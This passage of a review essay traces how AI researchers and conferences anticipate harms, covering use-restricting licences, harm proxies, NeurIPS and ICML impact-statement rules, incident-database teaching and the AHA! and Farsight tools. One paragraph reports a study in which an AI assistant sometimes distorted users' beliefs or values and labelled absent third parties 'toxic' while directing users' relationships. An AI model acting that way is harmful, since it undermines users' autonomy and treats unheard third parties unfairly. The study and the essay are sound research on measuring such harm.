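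Block lists nevertheless became common in the following years. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues studied 174,163 licensed repositories on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The share carrying a Responsible AI License, which restricts how people may use a model, rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24% by January 2024. The researchers also read 77 clauses from seven licences with use restrictions and found that nearly all simply prohibited something. Almost every licence covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

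One of their interviewees, a roboticist, needed a term against physical destruction, which other licences did not include. Presumably their drafters were thinking of software that produces text and images and did not consider machines that can hit someone.

### The missing proxies

Boyarskaya and colleagues do not offer a definitive method. They did not test the framework, for example by giving it to some authors and comparing their impact statements with those of others. They also do not explain how to rank the harms a researcher finds, or when to stop looking.

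They also call for "viable proxies" for assessing harms, without naming any. A proxy is something observable used in place of something that can't be observed. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains that computational systems often depend on concepts nobody can measure directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, and that many harms come from a mismatch between the concept and its measure. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of judging the quality of employees by their past salary. An employer who did this would mistake people underpaid in earlier jobs for worse workers.

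Good proxies are hard to find even for representational harm, which researchers have studied for years. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, including Olteanu, interviewed 12 people who evaluate systems based on large language models. All 12 had run into problems that kept them from using publicly available datasets, metrics or tools. One had examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many samples merely contained gender keywords. The same person wondered how to interpret a score: "when will this number become problematic?" Some interviewees gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to mitigate, which makes it less likely that anyone will learn how common these harms are.

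Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a proxy to study harm to autonomy on a large scale. They used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the team worked. They wanted to know whether conversations left people with false beliefs or value judgements that were not really their own, or led them to act against their values. Since a transcript seldom shows what users value or what they do next, they mainly rated each conversation's *potential* to have these effects. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Potential tended to be higher where there were aggravating factors such as a vulnerable user, which fits the 2020 paper's emphasis on vulnerability.

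Approval ratings would have been a more convenient proxy for harm, but a misleading one. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, so a company that relied on these ratings would have counted some of those conversations as successes. Boyarskaya and colleagues had recommended studying how people perceive harm, but people may not notice a loss of autonomy while it is happening. Transcripts also reveal little about stakeholders outside the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found cases in which the assistant labelled a third party "toxic" or "narcissistic", with no chance for that person to reply, and told the user what to do about the relationship.

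## Uptake from 2021 to 2026: conference rules, teaching and tools

NeurIPS required broader impact statements for only one year. In 2021 it replaced them with a checklist of questions on research practice and social impact that authors answer when they submit a paper. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, program chairs Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it.

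Most of the questions ask whether a paper discloses something, such as its limitations. Authors could answer "no" to some of them without risking rejection, and the chairs promised to tell reviewers to reward candour about possible harm. Authors could now discuss social impact anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted towards the page limit, which it had not in 2020. The chairs raised that limit from eight pages to nine.

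The chairs hoped the checklist would "surface issues that they might not have otherwise considered". Boyarskaya and colleagues had doubted that a checklist could do this. Their 2020 paper cites a fairness checklist co-written by one of the chairs, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, as an example of a well-researched list that does not prevent such oversights. The chairs mention listening to the 2020 workshop on broader impacts, but they do not mention this paper.

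### The rules in 2026

The checklist is still compulsory. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says authors are "not required to include a section titled 'broader impacts'" but "should still consider any potential negative societal impacts". It also publishes a code of ethics that names eight areas of particular concern: safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias. The list omits job losses, and few authors wrote about employment in 2020 either, so the code may not close that gap.

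The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) still requires a statement, which doesn't count towards the page limit. Its 2026 call for papers describes what the statement should contain in almost the same words that NeurIPS used in 2020. But authors whose work has only the well-established consequences of advancing machine learning may copy a stock sentence saying that the work has many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

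In 2020, NeurIPS offered theorists a stock sentence saying that their work had no foreseeable consequences. ICML's version is less overconfident but equally uninformative. ICML's organisers do encourage authors to consider whether they have more to say, and warn that the sentence will be visible if somebody later flags the paper for ethics review.

In its *Research Ethics* guidelines, ICML expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work. It adds that some risks may fall outside the reasonable scope of a paper, particularly when people apply general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". The sentiment classifier that people later used to predict suicidal intent could be such a case. The limit is fair, since nobody should have to list every conceivable use. But authors must judge for themselves which uses are speculative, and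 those who are poor at imagining the future will consider most uses speculative.

### Teaching past incidents

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) ask how to address failures of imagination. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, propose teaching students about harms that have already happened. They believe that AI failures recur largely because practitioners don't know the earlier cases and so can't imagine similar ones. For example, Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's software labelled videos of Black men as primates in 2021.

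They tried the idea in the first lecture of a graduate course on AI and society. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, then held more than 2,000 reports on over 400 incidents in which AI had caused or nearly caused harm. Each student looked through ten incidents, chose one, and noted who was responsible, who was harmed and how people had responded. Teams of four then searched for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it. The session took 80 minutes, with one questionnaire before it and another within three days after. Thirty-six students answered at least one questionnaire, 30 answered both, and there was no control group.

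Two thirds of the students said the database had increased their motivation for the course, and none said it had reduced it. More of them than before chose safety or accountability as the most urgent value in the use of AI, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. Some read about uses of AI that were new to them. One student was surprised that entertainment venues, including Radio City Music Hall, had used facial recognition to keep out certain lawyers.

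The students reported greater awareness, but these results don't show that they became better at foreseeing harms. Feffer and colleagues didn't ask them to predict the harms of an unfamiliar system before and after the lesson, which would have tested more directly whether past cases help people imagine new harms. Two of the three researchers also taught the course, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the answers.

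The researchers suspect that the change in priorities came from the database's many reports of accidents involving self-driving cars. If so, a collection of incidents can steer people towards certain harms, much as Boyarskaya and colleagues feared a checklist would.

Ignorance of earlier cases also explains only some of the repeated failures. The researchers also cite Tesla, whose Autopilot crashed into stationary emergency vehicles in 2018 and a stationary roadworks vehicle in 2022. Tesla almost certainly knew about its own crashes. One student concluded from the reports that many engineers had known the risks and done nothing until the media took an interest.

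### Asking crowds and a language model

Olteanu helped to build a tool that takes some of the imagining out of the developer's hands. *AHA!*, short for "Anticipating Harms of AI", produces examples of harm from a description of a planned system. In the team's hiring example, it works as follows:

1. The user describes the system, here software that a technology company uses to judge whether applicants are qualified.
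2. The tool lists stakeholders, who become the rows of a table. They include the applicant, future applicants, the hiring manager, the company, the software's developers and the applicant's family. The team wrote this list by hand and gave it to the language model GPT-3 as a pattern for the other scenarios.
3. The user chooses the columns, which are types of error. The software may reject a qualified person or accept an unqualified one, and may do so once or repeatedly.
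4. For each cell, the tool writes a short scenario in the second person. In one, "you" are a qualified applicant whom the software has judged unqualified, and the text breaks off at the point of explaining how this may harm you.
5. Crowd workers, whom the team paid for small online tasks, and GPT-3 each complete the scenario.

This is close to a working version of the 2020 framework, since it combines who is affected with what the system does. The same error can harm people in different rows differently. For example, when the system wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant loses the job and the company misses out on a good employee.

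The team tried the tool on five scenarios with 98 crowd workers and obtained 4,113 completions. They classed only 7% as not meaningful, mostly because the text made no sense. That figure understates how often the crowd workers gave poor answers, because the team had already flagged about 40% of the responses to each task and asked for replacements, after finding gibberish, text copied from Wikipedia and answers submitted within five seconds. To count as meaningful, a harm had to be real and relevant to the scenario, but it didn't have to be likely, or one that a developer would have missed.

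To compare the two sources, the team counted how many different types of harm each produced per stakeholder, on average.

| Scenario | Crowd workers | GPT-3 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic language in employees' messages | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Moderating social media posts | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Diagnosing disease | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Assessing loan applications | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

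In every scenario, the crowd workers and GPT-3 together gave examples of a wider range of harms than either did alone. Some of this gain would be expected from pooling two sets of answers, and the team didn't compare the pool with an equally large set from a single source. But the two sources also tended towards different harms, with GPT-3 giving more examples of lost opportunities, damage to well-being and poor service, and the crowd workers giving more examples of legal, reputational and representational harms.

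The type of error also usually mattered. In content moderation, failing to detect toxic posts led to more representational harms, while wrongly flagging harmless ones led to more allocational harms. All the table's columns describe errors, so it has no place for a perfectly accurate classifier that reads people's private messages without consent. The team acknowledges that a system can also do harm when it works as intended or when somebody uses it maliciously.

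### What the experts made of it

The team then interviewed nine people with expertise in responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company. Each first brainstormed harms for a scenario and then looked through the tool's list. All nine found sensible harms that they thought they would otherwise have missed. One regretted not having considered human content moderators, knowing how stressful their job is. This is better evidence for the conjecture of Boyarskaya and colleagues than a citation of their paper, because even specialists who were trying to think of harms overlooked some. It still relies on people's own judgement of what they would have thought of with more time.

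Several of the experts worried that instead of thinking up harms, a team using the tool would have to read hundreds of examples and decide which ones it could act on. One wanted severity ratings, but another asked whose values the ratings would reflect. Some also feared that developers would copy the results into an assessment form and never learn to anticipate harms themselves. The researchers recommend using the tool mainly as a second check, after people have tried on their own.

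Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024) built an open version of *AHA!* without crowd workers, described in *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*, a paper for the legal technology conference JURIX. They complain that the technical details of *AHA!* are not accessible, since its makers published neither the code nor the prompts. They wanted such a tool because the European Union's AI Act requires certain organisations to assess effects on fundamental rights before using high-risk AI, and small organisations may struggle to do this. They used GPT-3.5-turbo because GPT-3 was no longer available.

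On the same five scenarios, 93.7% of the new tool's usable cells contained a meaningful harm, which Zhang and colleagues consider comparable to the original result. This figure excludes the 9% of cells in which the scenario itself was faulty, and including them lowers it to about 85%. The difference between the two types of error was also less robust, appearing only in content moderation.

They then asked the model to also name the fundamental rights at stake and rate each harm's severity and likelihood. Only 58.2% of the usable cells for rights were meaningful, and the model sometimes mislabelled a right, for instance by calling the right to health the right to life. It also rated nearly every harm as severe and likely. Such ratings don't help a team sort hundreds of harms, so this version did not relieve the experts' main worry.

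Both language models are long out of date. A current one would probably write far fewer nonsensical answers, so these percentages are a poor guide to what such a tool could do in 2026. But better answers would not settle whose values should determine which harms to prioritize.

*Farsight* (2024), by Zijie Wang and colleagues, presents a tool that shows people news reports of related incidents while they write a prompt for an AI application. It also generates possible uses, stakeholders and harms, which the user can edit. In a study of 42 people who prototype AI applications, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using the tool. This study comes closer to measuring foresight than the classroom questionnaires did.

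### Impact statements for responsible AI research

The 2020 paper criticised fairness researchers for overlooking the side effects of their own methods. Olteanu returned to this point with Ekstrand and two other new co-authors in *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023). They argue that people who study the ethics of AI also suffer from failures of imagination, partly because they assume their work is beneficial. For example, making a system fair can lend respectability to something nobody should build. They cite a satirical paper from 2019 about improving an algorithm for turning elderly people into slurry.

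They want papers in this field to include four things:

- A *positionality statement* explains how the researchers' backgrounds, experiences and goals may affect their approach.
- An *ethical considerations statement* covers concerns that they dealt with while doing the work.
- A *discussion of limitations* covers weaknesses in the methods.
- An *adverse impact statement* considers what harm the work might do once other people use it.

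Ethical considerations and possible adverse impacts are easy to confuse. If researchers pay crowd workers to label harmful content, the effect on those workers is an ethical consideration. If the researchers then recommend the method to others in their paper, the effect on future workers is a possible adverse impact.

Olteanu and colleagues also advise authors to separate anticipating harms from mitigating them, because people otherwise tend to focus on problems they know how to fix. The *AHA!* team gives a similar reason, citing research that recommends producing many ideas before narrowing them down. Some experts they interviewed would have preferred a suggested remedy next to each harm. That is understandable for people with a product to release, but pairing harms with remedies might make a harm without a known remedy seem less worth recording.

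The viewpoint ends with its own adverse impact statement. The four researchers concede that their proposal won't solve every problem and that the statements might repeat the field's existing priorities. So many requirements could overwhelm researchers or even put them off responsible AI work. Positionality statements in particular can expose researchers from marginalised groups to prejudice or reveal who wrote an anonymous submission.

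When the viewpoint appeared, neither of the field's best-known conferences explicitly asked authors to consider the adverse impacts of their own work. Both now invite them to do so. The viewpoint clearly influenced the call for papers for the *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (AIES, 2026), which refers authors to it for an explanation of adverse impact statements. The call allows an extra page for optional statements on ethical considerations, positionality and adverse impact. But Olteanu and colleagues had wanted conferences to require adverse impact statements, and far fewer authors wrote a statement at NeurIPS once it became optional.

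The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) also makes these statements optional. FAccT (2026) tells authors to leave positionality statements out of anonymous submissions if the details might identify them, which addresses one of the risks acknowledged in the viewpoint. However, it combines ethical considerations and adverse impacts in a single statement and asks authors how they mitigated both, so it doesn't follow the advice to keep anticipation and mitigation separate. The only closing statement FAccT requires from all authors is about whether they used generative AI to prepare the paper.
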